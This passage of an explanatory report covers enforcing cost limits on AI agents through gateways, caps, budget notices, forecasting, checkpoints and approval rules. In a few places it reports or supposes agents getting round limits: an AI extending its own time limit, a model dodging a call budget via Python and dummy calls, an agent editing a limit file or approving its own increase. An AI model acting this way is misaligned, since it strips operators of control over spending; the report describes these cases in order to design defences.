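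A gateway also can't limit calls that bypass it. If the agent finds a vendor's key in a configuration file, it can call the model directly. The operator can prevent this by keeping the vendor's keys in the gateway and giving agents only credentials for the gateway. Cloudflare's limits apply only to models with known prices, and Cloudflare calls its cost figures a best-effort estimate, so the invoice may differ.

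The gateway's largest omission is spending on anything other than model calls. It would have counted $3 of the email agent's $135 and missed nearly all of the DN42 agent's bill.

Other companies offer similar gateways, including AWS, which announced Amazon Bedrock Gateway at its re:Invent conference in December 2026. Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent* quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying that each user, group or application gets a dollar budget "that's enforced before a request ever gets to the model". Companies can see their spending within minutes. If the budget check uses the same figures, an agent could keep spending for a few minutes after passing its limit. ITPro's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (2026) adds that administrators can block spending when a limit is reached, so a company that wants a hard limit should confirm that it has chosen one.

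Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes daily, weekly and monthly caps on each developer's spending. The gateway blocks the next request after a developer passes the cap, so the request that crosses it goes through. A daily cap limits a runaway agent more tightly than a monthly one, because the agent can spend only one day's allowance before the next morning.

Zuplo's *Budgets and Costs* describes a gateway that, like Redpanda's, lets requests through by default if its metering service fails, even for an application already over its budget. The operator can change one setting to reject them instead.

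### When a cap stops a working service

The usual objection to hard caps is that they can take a working service offline. Suppose a shop's website uses a model to answer customers, and a news report brings ten times the usual visitors. Spending rises tenfold for a good reason, and the cap shuts the site down when it is busiest. Help Net Security points out that the traffic that uses up the budget is also what makes an application worth keeping online. OpenAI likewise warns that hard limits can interrupt production traffic.

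A cap also gives outsiders a way to cause an outage. Anyone who can make a public agent do work that costs money can use up its monthly budget on purpose, and the agent then stops serving everyone else. Without a cap, the agent keeps running during the same attack, and the account owner is charged for the extra work.

Billing data can also be wrong. On 17 July 2026, a configuration change at AWS broke the unit conversions in its billing system. The Next Web's *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges* reports that a customer who had paid 19 cents the month before received an estimate of nearly $2.5 billion. The false figures triggered budget and anomaly alerts, according to AWS's statement in The Stack (2026). A budget action that denies access to models uses the same estimates, so it would presumably have blocked accounts that had spent almost nothing. AWS expected to show corrected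 amounts by noon the next day. The operators of any blocked accounts would have had to notice the mistake and lift the denial themselves.

AWS also paused updates to estimated bills during the repair. This stopped the false totals from growing, but any control that relied on those updates may have missed real spending in the meantime.

Stopping a service can destroy work, too. When AWS's optional control pauses the most expensive resources in a project, AWS terminates virtual machines after saving copies of their disks. It also deletes reserved model capacity on Bedrock, which it can't pause, and if the customer had fine-tuned a model, AWS deletes the model's weights. The customer then has to train the model again, which could cost more than the spending limit itself, such as $500 when the limit is $100.

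These are good reasons not to put one low cap on everything a company runs, but weaker reasons to leave agents uncapped, because the operator can usually separate the agents from the service. If the shop's developers give their agents a separate account, a cap on it doesn't affect the website. AWS intends its spend limits mainly for experiments, learning and testing, where most of the runaway jobs in this field occur. It accepts them for live services only when a brief pause would be tolerable.

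Separate accounts don't help when the agent is the service, as with a chatbot that answers customers, but a narrow cap can still limit the damage. The shop could cap the model behind the chatbot and leave its checkout running, which Google's one-service caps make easy. The re:Post recipe similarly gives each team its own role and budget so that one team's overspending doesn't block the others.

Another option is to slow the service or make it cheaper without stopping it. Cloudflare's gateway can send requests to a cheaper model once the main model's budget runs out. In the open-source Claude Code AWS Gateway, *Budgets* offers a choice of notifying, throttling or blocking users who reach their limits.

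Like the rate limits described earlier, throttling slows spending but doesn't cap the total. If the agency's stolen keys had kept working at a tenth of their original speed, the attackers would have spent $58 an hour and reached $14,000 in ten days. The cheaper model needs its own budget for the same reason. An operator who throttles at $100 might therefore block at $300 and use the time in between to decide whether to raise the limit or revoke the key.

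## How agents behave when they are given a budget

An account cap works whether or not the agent knows about it. An operator can also state a budget in the prompt, for example by telling the email agent that it has $20 for the whole job. This is an advisory budget, which the model may take into account when it picks a machine or decides whether to run another test. An enforced budget is a software check that refuses the next paid action when the money runs out.

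If the email agent knows it has $20, it may compare three small models instead of twenty and do without a GPU. But stating the budget in the prompt doesn't prevent it from renting twenty machines at $2 an hour each and passing $20 in half an hour. If the budget is enforced but the agent isn't told about it, the operator's money is safe, but the agent plans as if it had no limit. It could spend $19 setting up a thorough comparison and hit the limit before reading the first result.

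Telling agents their limit may not keep them within it. In Heng's test, most teams went over their limit despite seeing a live count of their commands. An operator who wants agents to plan sensibly and also wants to cap the bill therefore needs to both state the budget and enforce it.

### Budget notices during a run

*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of directing a long task. In both, a model called the controller decides what to do next and hands work to other model-driven workers. Every call by the controller or a worker counts towards one budget.

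The Direct Control Agent works in one long conversation and chooses each action in a single call. Its instructions state the total number of calls it can make. Each time the run uses another tenth of them, the software adds a line with the calls used and remaining. At nine tenths, it adds a "FINISH NOW" message telling the agent to submit its best answer and warning that the system will otherwise submit the latest worker's output. The agent can ignore all these messages, so only the automatic submission at the end is enforced.

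Adding notices to the end of the conversation also keeps the prompt cache usable, which updating a figure at the top would not.

The Meta-Reasoning Agent makes each decision in four stages: it assesses what the run has found, proposes next steps, evaluates them and dispatches workers. Only the evaluation stage is given the budget. Dahal and colleagues keep it from the proposal stage so that valuable ideas that would use a lot of the budget still get considered. The evaluation prompt also states that each round of deliberation uses four calls before any worker starts. An agent that rents machines would similarly need their prices to weigh the cost of a job.

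On ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program by observing how the original behaves, and the score is the share of hidden tests that the copy passes.

| Model | Controller | Score with 400 calls | Score with 1,200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Direct | About 64% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Meta-reasoning | 64.1% | 71.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Direct | 62.7% | 65.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | Meta-reasoning | 56.6% | 67.2% |

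With GPT-5.5, direct control used only about 18% of its 1,200 calls, or roughly 216, so tripling the allowance changed little. A run of that length would have shown the agent the total and a single notice. Meta-reasoning used 89% to 101% of the allowance, depending on the model, and its scores kept rising. With Opus 4.8 and 400 calls, however, it did worse than direct control, probably because deliberation used too much of the budget.

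The prompts may explain part of the difference in spending. On ProgramBench, the evaluation stage's prompt includes the question "would one more worker dispatch add more than nothing?" and an instruction to continue if the answer is yes. The direct controller has no such instruction. An operator who writes a rule like this should expect the bill to come close to the spending limit.

The extra work was sometimes not worth it. Opus 4.8 scored 4.5 points higher with meta-reasoning at 1,200 calls than with direct control at 400. On a set of chess problems, meta-reasoning did worse than direct control, and a preliminary look at the runs suggested that repeated checking had overturned correct answers.

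### What changes when the agent sees what is left

Every system in that comparison received budget information, so the scores don't show whether the notices helped. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*. Their agents answered difficult research questions using a web search tool and a tool for opening pages, each limited to 100 calls. In some runs, a component called Budget Tracker started by giving brief advice on using the budget, then reported how many calls remained after every tool result.

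The tracker raised accuracy in all nine combinations of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) and three sets of questions. The gains were small, from 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points, and some were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Still, chance is unlikely to explain gains in all nine combinations. The tracker supplied both advice and a running count, so the advice may have helped as much as the count.

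The costs for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set of questions are more informative.

| Budget Tracker | Calls allowed per tool | Average searches made | Average cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 7.9 | 5.2 cents | 10.3% |
| No | 30 | 13.8 | 8.0 cents | 10.5% |
| No | 100 | 14.2 | 9.9 cents | 12.6% |
| Yes | 10 | 8.5 | 6.8 cents | 12.8% |

Without the tracker, the agent made only 14 of its 100 permitted searches. Liu and colleagues found that it stopped early because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck. Typical runs therefore leave most of a generous budget unused, and the limit mainly affects unusual runs.

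Liu and colleagues report that a tracker showing an agent its remaining budget cut costs by 31.3%, but this compares a tracked agent allowed 10 calls per tool with an untracked one allowed 100. When both were allowed 10, the tracked agent cost about 31% more, so the saving came from the lower limit. The tracked agent used the additional money well, but an operator who shows an agent a large remaining balance may end up with a larger bill.

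These models are now old, but GPT-5.5's 216 calls show that some agents still stop early. Neither study involved rented machines, where a simple count of money spent would mislead the agent. Suppose an agent with $100 has spent $20 and has just started a machine with $60 reserved until its deletion time. If the budget notice shows $80 remaining, the agent may start another $60 job, so the notice should also subtract the reserved $60 and show $20.

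### How well agents predict their own costs

If agents could forecast their costs, an operator could ask for an estimate before approving a run. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), Bai, Huang and colleagues asked eight models to predict how many tokens they would use on 500 real software problems. The models could explore the code first but had to give an estimate instead of a fix.

The correlation between predicted and actual token use was at most 0.39, so the predictions accounted for at most about 15% of the variation. Every model's predictions tended to be too low, especially for input tokens.

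Better reasoning can't remove all of the error in an agent's cost estimates, because costs vary between runs of the same problem. On average, a model's most expensive run on a problem cost about twice as much as its cheapest, and some runs differed by a factor of 30. Making the estimate can also be expensive. Two older Claude models spent more than twice the cost of the task on predicting that cost, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% of it.

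When agents estimate a task's cost as a range instead of a single number, they make the range too narrow. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) collected ranges from agents that should have contained the true cost 90% of the time. Ranges given at the start of a task contained it 52.7% of the time, rising to 77.0% when the agents updated them after each call.

TokenCast is a small forecasting program that learns from records of past runs. Each call in a run processes the earlier history again, so if one stretch adds *g* tokens and the next makes *n* calls, TokenCast adds *n* × *g* tokens to its forecast for the next stretch.

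TokenCast's ranges contained the true cost 82.0% of the time at the start and 91.2% after updates. Part of the improvement came from making the starting ranges about twice as wide as the agents' own. Its single-number forecasts were 2.2% worse on average than the best alternative at the start, but 27.8% better once calls had finished. Much of what determines the cost seems to become visible only during the run.

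Ouyang and colleagues also replayed 288 recorded runs to compare stopping based on the forecasts with stopping at a fixed budget. Using the forecasts would have taken 21.3% fewer tokens, with the same share of runs reaching their recorded end. However, the replay didn't measure task success, and a run can reach its end and still fail.

### Recognising a run that will fail

An agent could save money without an accurate forecast by stopping early when it notices that its task is hopeless. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs by five models and, at each turn, asked the model that had produced the run to estimate the remaining cost or declare the task impossible. The tasks were puzzles, web research, software problems and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space.

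All five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it, on every type of task. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most of the change in these ratings came in the last fifth of the budget, when little money was left to save.

Even so, stopping a run at the first "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant saved the most but gave the most false alarms. Suppose 100 runs cost $3 each and 40 fail. If the rule halves the cost of the failures and loses three successes, it saves $60, or $20 for each lost success. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a finished task is worth. The savings don't account for the cost of asking the model at every turn.

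Multiplying the average cost per turn so far by the number of turns left often predicted remaining spending in the warehouse as well as the models did. An operator can do this in ordinary software without trusting the agent's judgement.

Bai and colleagues suggest using agents' estimates for early warnings or to ask for approval before an expensive run. That seems about right, because estimates that tend to be low are a poor basis for an enforced limit. For the same reason, Ye and Tan's option of dividing a budget according to what agents request could leave many of them short.

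### Why the check belongs outside the agent's loop

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends putting cost controls outside the agent's control loop and checking the budget before each action. AWS applies these controls at its gateway, partly so that someone who manipulates the agent's prompt can't bypass the limit. An agent may also lose a limit written in its prompt when it summarises the history of a long run.

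A limit in a settings file gives no added protection if the agent can edit the file. An agent that has to repair a stopped job may reasonably conclude that the limit is the fault it needs to fix. The AI Scientist similarly tried to extend its own time limit. A limit is hard only if the agent's tools and credentials can't change the limit, the spending record or the program that compares them. The program that runs the agent's loop can do the checking if the agent's tools can't reach it, for example because the tools run in a separate container.

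AWS suggests limits per cycle, per task and per day. Suppose they are $1, $20 and $100. A loop that spends 50 cents a cycle never reaches the first limit, but the second stops it after 40 cycles. If something keeps restarting the task, each new attempt gets another $20, but the daily limit prevents a sixth attempt.

An enforced limit still controls only what it counts. Dahal and colleagues ran into this with another system in their comparison, whose model could write Python code. Only model calls counted towards the budget, so the model could work in Python without using any of it, and it often solved the task that way. The researchers then required every block of code to call another model, but the model added dummy calls and carried on as before. They finally replaced the workspace with one that rejected code containing loops or arithmetic before running it.

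Solving the task in Python was an easy way to get the answer, so the model need not have intended to cheat. A budget that counts only tokens gives an agent with cloud access a similar shortcut, because it makes machine time look free.

### Stopping without losing the work

When spending reaches the limit, the software can stop everything immediately, allow a little more spending to save the work, or ask a person for more money. Suppose a training job needs 30 hours on a machine that costs $10 an hour, and the budget is $200. Writing a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from which training can resume, takes three minutes and costs 50 cents. The table excludes storage and restart time.

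| What happens at the limit | Training kept | Further cost to finish | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job stops at once with no checkpoint | None | $300 | $500 |
| The job stops at once, having saved every two hours | 18 hours | $122.50 | $322.50 |
| Training stops at $199 and the job saves | 19.9 hours | $101 | $300.50 |
| The machine waits 12 hours for a person's answer | 20 hours | $220 | $420 |

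Stopping abruptly at the $200 limit keeps spending within it, but wastes the whole $200 if no checkpoint has been saved. Holding back $1 for a final save avoids almost all of this loss. The system has to prevent the agent from spending this reserve, because an agent that only knows it should keep $1 may still spend it.

The agent may also not have enough budget left to carry out a final save. If it has waited hours for the job, its prompt cache has expired, and a single closing call with a long history could use up the entire $1 reserve. It is better to have ordinary software save the model and delete the machine. The enforcement program should accept requests to delete machines even when the balance is zero, since refusing them can only increase the bill.

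Regular checkpoints protect against stops that come without warning, such as a crash or a provider's pause. If each save takes *s* hours and the job saves every *τ* hours, a run of *H* hours spends about *sH*/*τ* hours on saving. An unexpected stop loses *τ*/2 hours of training on average. The total is lowest at

*τ* = √(2*sH*).

If each save takes three minutes and the run lasts 20 hours, the interval between saves is about 1.4 hours. Saving and the expected loss together cost about $14.

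Agents that write software can prepare for a forced stop by keeping their work usable throughout. Dahal and colleagues told their ProgramBench workers to keep the program in a state that compiles and to commit their changes (record them in the project's history) before reporting back. A forced stop between assignments then still left something to submit. The system checked the budget only between rounds and let workers already running finish, so some runs used about 101% of their allowance. Reserving each worker's maximum cost in advance would have prevented that.

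AWS recommends slowing agents down as a daily budget runs low and reserving abrupt cutoffs for individual runaway sessions. But slowing model calls can increase the total cost of a rented machine, because the provider charges by the hour and the agent takes longer to decide what to do with the machine.

Asking a person to raise the limit makes sense when the work is going well and only the estimate was wrong. In the example, though, the idle machine adds $120 to the bill while the request waits for approval. If the software saves the model and deletes the machine before sending the request, waiting until Monday costs only storage. The request should include the amount spent, the estimated cost to finish and what the checkpoint contains, so that whoever can approve it can judge whether the remaining ten hours are worth $101.

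## How high to set a ceiling and who may raise it

A $200 budget was too small for the 30-hour training job. Giving every run a very large budget would keep such jobs from being stopped, but runs that were never going to succeed would use it up too. The best cap depends on how many more tasks succeed when it rises and what those tasks are worth.

### Cost per success

An operator can compare caps by working out what each successful task costs. For a cap *c*,

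cost per success = (average cost of an attempt cut off at *c*) / (share of tasks that finish within *c*).

Suppose 80% of tasks finish after spending $2, 15% finish after $10, and 5% never finish.

| Cap | Average cost per attempt | Tasks finished | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $2.00 | 80% | $2.50 |
| $5 | $2.60 | 80% | $3.25 |
| $10 | $3.60 | 95% | $3.79 |
| $100 | $8.10 | 95% | $8.53 |

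With a $10 cap, 80% of attempts cost $2 and the other 20% cost $10, which averages $3.60. Dividing by 0.95 gives $3.79.

The $2 cap has the lowest cost per success but isn't necessarily the best choice. Raising it to $10 adds $1.60 to the average cost of an attempt and finishes another 15% of the tasks, so each extra success costs $1.60/0.15 = $10.67. This is more than $10 because the operator also spends another $8 on every task that never finishes.

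Whether the higher cap is worthwhile therefore depends on the value of the harder tasks. Over 1,000 tasks, the higher cap costs another $1,600 and lets the system finish 150 more. Those 150 are worth $7,500 to the operator at $50 each, but only $750 at $5 each.

The $5 and $100 caps are bad choices no matter how much a finished task is worth, because each costs more than the next lower cap and finishes no additional tasks. A good cap is just above a cost at which many tasks finish.

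When costs are spread out more evenly, the operator can decide whether to raise the cap one dollar at a time. If a run that has reached the cap has a probability *h* of finishing within the next dollar, and a finished task is worth *v* dollars, the extra dollar is worth spending when *hv* is above 1. For $50 tasks, that means raising the cap as long as more than 2% of the unfinished runs finish with each additional dollar. This shortcut fails when costs come in clusters. In the example, nothing finishes between $2 and $10, so an operator using it would leave the cap at $2 even for $50 tasks.

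A task should count as finished only if its result is usable. If reviewers reject a tenth of the work done under the $2 cap, the cost per usable result is $2.78.

### Why a few long runs dominate the bill

With the $10 cap, the 20% of tasks that cost more than $2 account for 56% of the bill. With the $100 cap, the 5% of tasks that never finish account for 62% by themselves.

In tests, coding agents' failed runs also tend to be more expensive than their successful ones. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) studied 35 releases of one coding agent and found that unresolved tasks used nearly 2.7 times as many tokens as resolved ones. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which tested four agents on bugs that needed changes in several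 places, failed repairs cost between 1.3 and 5.4 times as much as successful ones. For one of those agents, Gemini CLI, failures made up 87.7% of the total cost.

As with looping runs, hard tasks may cause both the high cost and the failure. Even so, a cap set above the cost of most successful runs saves money mostly on runs that would have failed.

An operator who plans from a typical run will miss the tokens used in failed runs. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) includes them by dividing all the output tokens an agent used by the number of tasks it solved. By this measure, the model Gemma needed 45,390 tokens per success in OCaml, 1.4 to 1.9 times as many as in three other languages. A single cap for all kinds of work would be too loose for some and too tight for others.

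The figures for the formula can come from a trial with a generous cap. Fifty tasks are enough to show where most runs finish, but not to reveal rare disasters. A fault that affects 1% of runs has a 61% chance of not appearing in fifty. Bai and colleagues also found that the most expensive problems varied most from run to run, so the high end of the cost distribution, which affects the bill most, is the hardest to measure.

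### Caps in published experiments

*Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) tested SPELL, a system in which the model writes the program that controls its own loop. The caps per task were $3 for questions about long documents, $5 for command-line work and simulated apps, and $10 for software bugs. No SPELL run with GPT-5.4 reached its cap, and the most expensive run cost $2.66.

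A cap that no run reaches does not affect the results, and it still limits the damage if something goes wrong. With the cap, the 80 command-line tasks could have cost at most $400, but they cost $40.72 at the highest reasoning effort.

OpenAI's Codex did the same 80 tasks without a dollar cap. At high effort it spent $83.86, an average of about $1.05 per task, but two tasks accounted for $24.64, or 29% of the total. O'Connor calculates that counting each of those two as $5 would have lowered the total by 17.5%. At low and medium effort, where one task at each level passed $5, the same change would have lowered the totals by 4.1% and 13.4%.

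This calculation changes the costs but not the results. If both expensive runs were among Codex's 43 successes, a real cap would have saved $7.32 for each success it lost, which is a bad trade for most software work.

O'Connor's experiments with several agents working together show two practical problems with limits. A 900-second limit did not take effect in the first 12 trials of one model, and one of them ran for 2,226 seconds. The limit stopped eight trials of another model, but their usage data were unavailable. An operator who averaged only the surviving records would leave out the runs most likely to be expensive and underestimate what the next batch will cost.

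Mathematical research is a much harder case. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each attempt had a cap of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none. At $300 an attempt, Astra's 68 attempts would cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution.

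The research organisation Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, then made more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Total spending passed $220,000 and the number of solved problems rose to five, so the three extra solutions cost more than $60,000 each on average. This comparison is rough because, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns, the agent's setup and the number of attempts per problem varied.

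The 14 successful attempts, which include repeat solutions to some problems by Astra, cost $4,566 in total, about 2% of all the money spent. Nearly all the rest went on attempts that proved nothing.

A lower cap can raise the cost per success. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, at costs from $47 to $271. A $300 cap lets all six finish, at an average of $159. A $100 cap would have stopped four, and the formula then gives $266 per success, because the operator still pays $100 for each attempt that it cuts off. For three other problems, no solution cost less than $363.

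Reaching the cap also doesn't prove that a task is impossible. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 17 of its 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. For some tasks, waiting for a better model may be cheaper than raising the cap on the current one.

The $300 cap didn't work as intended for Astra. OpenAI hadn't published the model's prices, so the software used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that stopped at a recorded $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. The benchmark run cost more than $35,000 at the correct prices, and the $20,000 figure is what it would have cost if the software had used them. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by excluding a solution that had cost $405. They couldn't correct the agent's behaviour during the run, because its budget tool showed about $140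 remaining when the agent had already spent the full $300.

### Uber's cap on each employee

Companies often cap spending per person instead of per task. Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had encouraged use with a leaderboard that ranked teams by total usage. Willison (2026), in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, adds that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could predict how popular coding agents would become. The overspend may therefore reflect a low forecast as much as waste.

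Uber then limited every employee to $1,500 a month for each agentic coding tool, such as Cursor or Claude Code. An Uber spokesperson confirmed the limit to Bloomberg (*Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, 2026). Spending on one tool doesn't count towards the limit for another, so an employee who uses two can spend $3,000 a month. A thousand such employees could spend $36 million a year without anyone exceeding a limit. Staff can follow their usage on a dashboard and ask for permission to go over, according to PYMNTS's *Uber Caps AI Coding Costs After Exhausting Annual Budget*.

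Other companies can't simply copy Uber's cap. According to data from Ramp, a corporate-card provider, cited by Mint, the 1% of Ramp's customers that spend the most on AI per employee average about $7,450 per employee a month, while the median customer spends $11. Uber's cap would stop much of the work at the top 1% and have no effect on the median customer.

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what a per-person cap would cut. It compares five weeks of token use by 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains with their commits. The heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of all tokens, so a uniform cap would mostly limit their use.

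Up to 39% of all tokens didn't vary with the number of commits in a week. Some of these tokens were wasted, but others went to research, planning and design that never led to a commit. The share was 36% among the heaviest users and just over half among everyone else, but the heaviest users use so many tokens overall that they still account for about 72% of these. Capping the heaviest users would reduce waste, but it would also cut spending that produces code, and the two can't be distinguished by token count.

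Agarwal and colleagues suggest making the same work cheaper before capping engineers, such as by caching repeated context and sending routine calls to cheaper models. If a company does set budgets per person, several weeks of usage are a much better basis than one, because the ranking of engineers changed a good deal between single weeks. It should also revise the budgets when a new model comes out, because engineers used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits in weeks when they worked with a newly released model.

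### Amazon's layered guidance

AWS recommends limits per cycle, task and day, with throttling before a cutoff. It also recommends that teams review costs before they deploy an expensive new tool, a model upgrade or a change that lets an agent do more by itself.

AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* arranges these practices into five maturity levels. At the lowest level, a company discovers overruns on its monthly bill. Companies add the three enforced limits at the third level, and throttling and approvals at the fourth. AWS also tells companies to report cost per completed task alongside total spending, which is similar to the cost-per-success method.

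An operator can use the task limit to set the daily limit. Suppose the operator in the first example chooses the $10 cap and runs 100 independent tasks a day. The average daily bill is $360, with a standard deviation of $32. A daily limit of $500 would almost never interrupt work on a normal day. If a fault made every task run to its cap, the limit would stop the agents after 50 tasks, saving $500 of the $1,000 they would otherwise spend.

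AWS offers no measurements to support this guidance, but other sources support parts of it. Heng's teams stayed within their limit only when software outside the agents enforced it, O'Connor's figures show that a task cap can trim a few very expensive runs, and the JetBrains data support a review after a model upgrade. The three layers are still a sensible precaution, but none of these studies tests them together or compares throttling with a plain cutoff, so the claim that throttling preserves useful work is untested here.

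At the third level, AWS uses alerts at two and three standard deviations from normal. In the example, a few long runs raise the standard deviation so much that the higher threshold for a single run would be $13.20. Each run is capped at $10, so that alert would never go off. An alert on the share of runs that reach their cap would work better.

### Who may raise a cap

Whoever approves an increase should be responsible for the money and use a login the agent can't access. Otherwise, an agent that can post from its operator's chat account could approve its own request. The engineer who started the run can reasonably approve small increases, provided an account cap still limits the total. Larger requests should go to the budget owner.

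The approver should consider what the extra money is likely to buy, not how much the run has already spent. In the example, a run that has used $2 without finishing has a 75% chance of finishing for another $8, while a run that has used $10 has no chance. The approver should refuse the second run, even though the money already invested makes it harder to abandon.

An increase should cover one run, have a fixed amount and expire on a set date, when the old cap returns. If a team raises a $100 monthly cap to $500 for one urgent job and nobody lowers it again, a runaway agent can later spend $500, even though no one decided that this was an acceptable loss.

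It is useful to let an agent request more money, since it may be able to report that only one test remains. But agents tend to underestimate their costs, so the software should attach the spending record to the request. It should also allow only one request per run and treat an unanswered request as refused. Without those rules, an agent stuck in a loop could send requests all night until someone approved one just to stop the messages.

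Automatic increases defeat the purpose of a cap, because a runaway agent triggers each increase by spending up to the limit. If software raises a $100 cap by 20% whenever spending reaches it, the cap passes $1,000 after 13 increases and can keep rising.

Limits based on recent spending have a slower version of this problem. For the highest level of maturity, AWS recommends automatically refreshing alert thresholds from rolling baselines. Suppose an alert goes off when a week's spending is more than double the previous week's. Weekly spending that grows by 50% each week never triggers it, but rises from $100 to $1,139 in six weeks. A moving alert can catch sudden jumps, but it needs a higher, fixed cap that only a person can raise.

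An operator could release a budget in stages, for example by letting a run spend $2 and automatically releasing another $8 if its tests show progress. The cap is $10 from the start, because the operator has already accepted that maximum.

### When a tight cap costs more than it saves

The main argument against tight caps is that they use up staff time, which is often worth more than the computing they save. Suppose the operator keeps the $2 cap and has an engineer review every run that reaches it. At $100 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $16.67, and the 20 reviews needed in every 100 tasks cost $333. Even an engineer who recognised all five hopeless runs would save only $40 of computing, so setting the cap at $10 from the start is far cheaper.

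Reviews make sense for larger sums. If a quarter of the requests are hopeless, as here, and the engineer always spots them, a $16.67 review saves more than it costs, on average, once the extra spending exceeds about $67.

Tight caps can also stop useful work. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents could turn their abilities into efficient, reusable tools within a stated budget. Some agents improved substantially when the researchers let them continue after the budget ran out, but most fell short for other reasons. In 39 of the 60 original runs, the agent declared the task complete. One agent submitted a file with only 49 answers and had nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

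Experiments are especially vulnerable to cuts because nobody can put a value on them beforehand. When Agarwal and colleagues analysed a survey of JetBrains staff, they found that respondents said in 59% of answers about coding agents that the week's work had created experiments and learning without tangible value so far. That work looks like waste when judged by output per dollar, and a manager under pressure to save money would probably cut it first. AWS also warns against restricting agents so heavily that they complete fewer tasks.

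These are good arguments for raising the cap on each run, but not for removing it. In the example, raising the cap from $2 to $10 lets the system finish 15 more tasks in every hundred. Raising it from $10 to $100 adds $4.50 to the average cost of an attempt, but no more tasks get finished. The tasks that would benefit from an unlimited budget are also hard to tell apart from those that will never finish.

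For experiments, a company can give each team a fixed monthly sum to spend without asking. With $200 and a $10 cap on each run, a team can try at least 20 ideas without explaining any of them, and the company can lose at most $200 a month on that team's model calls.
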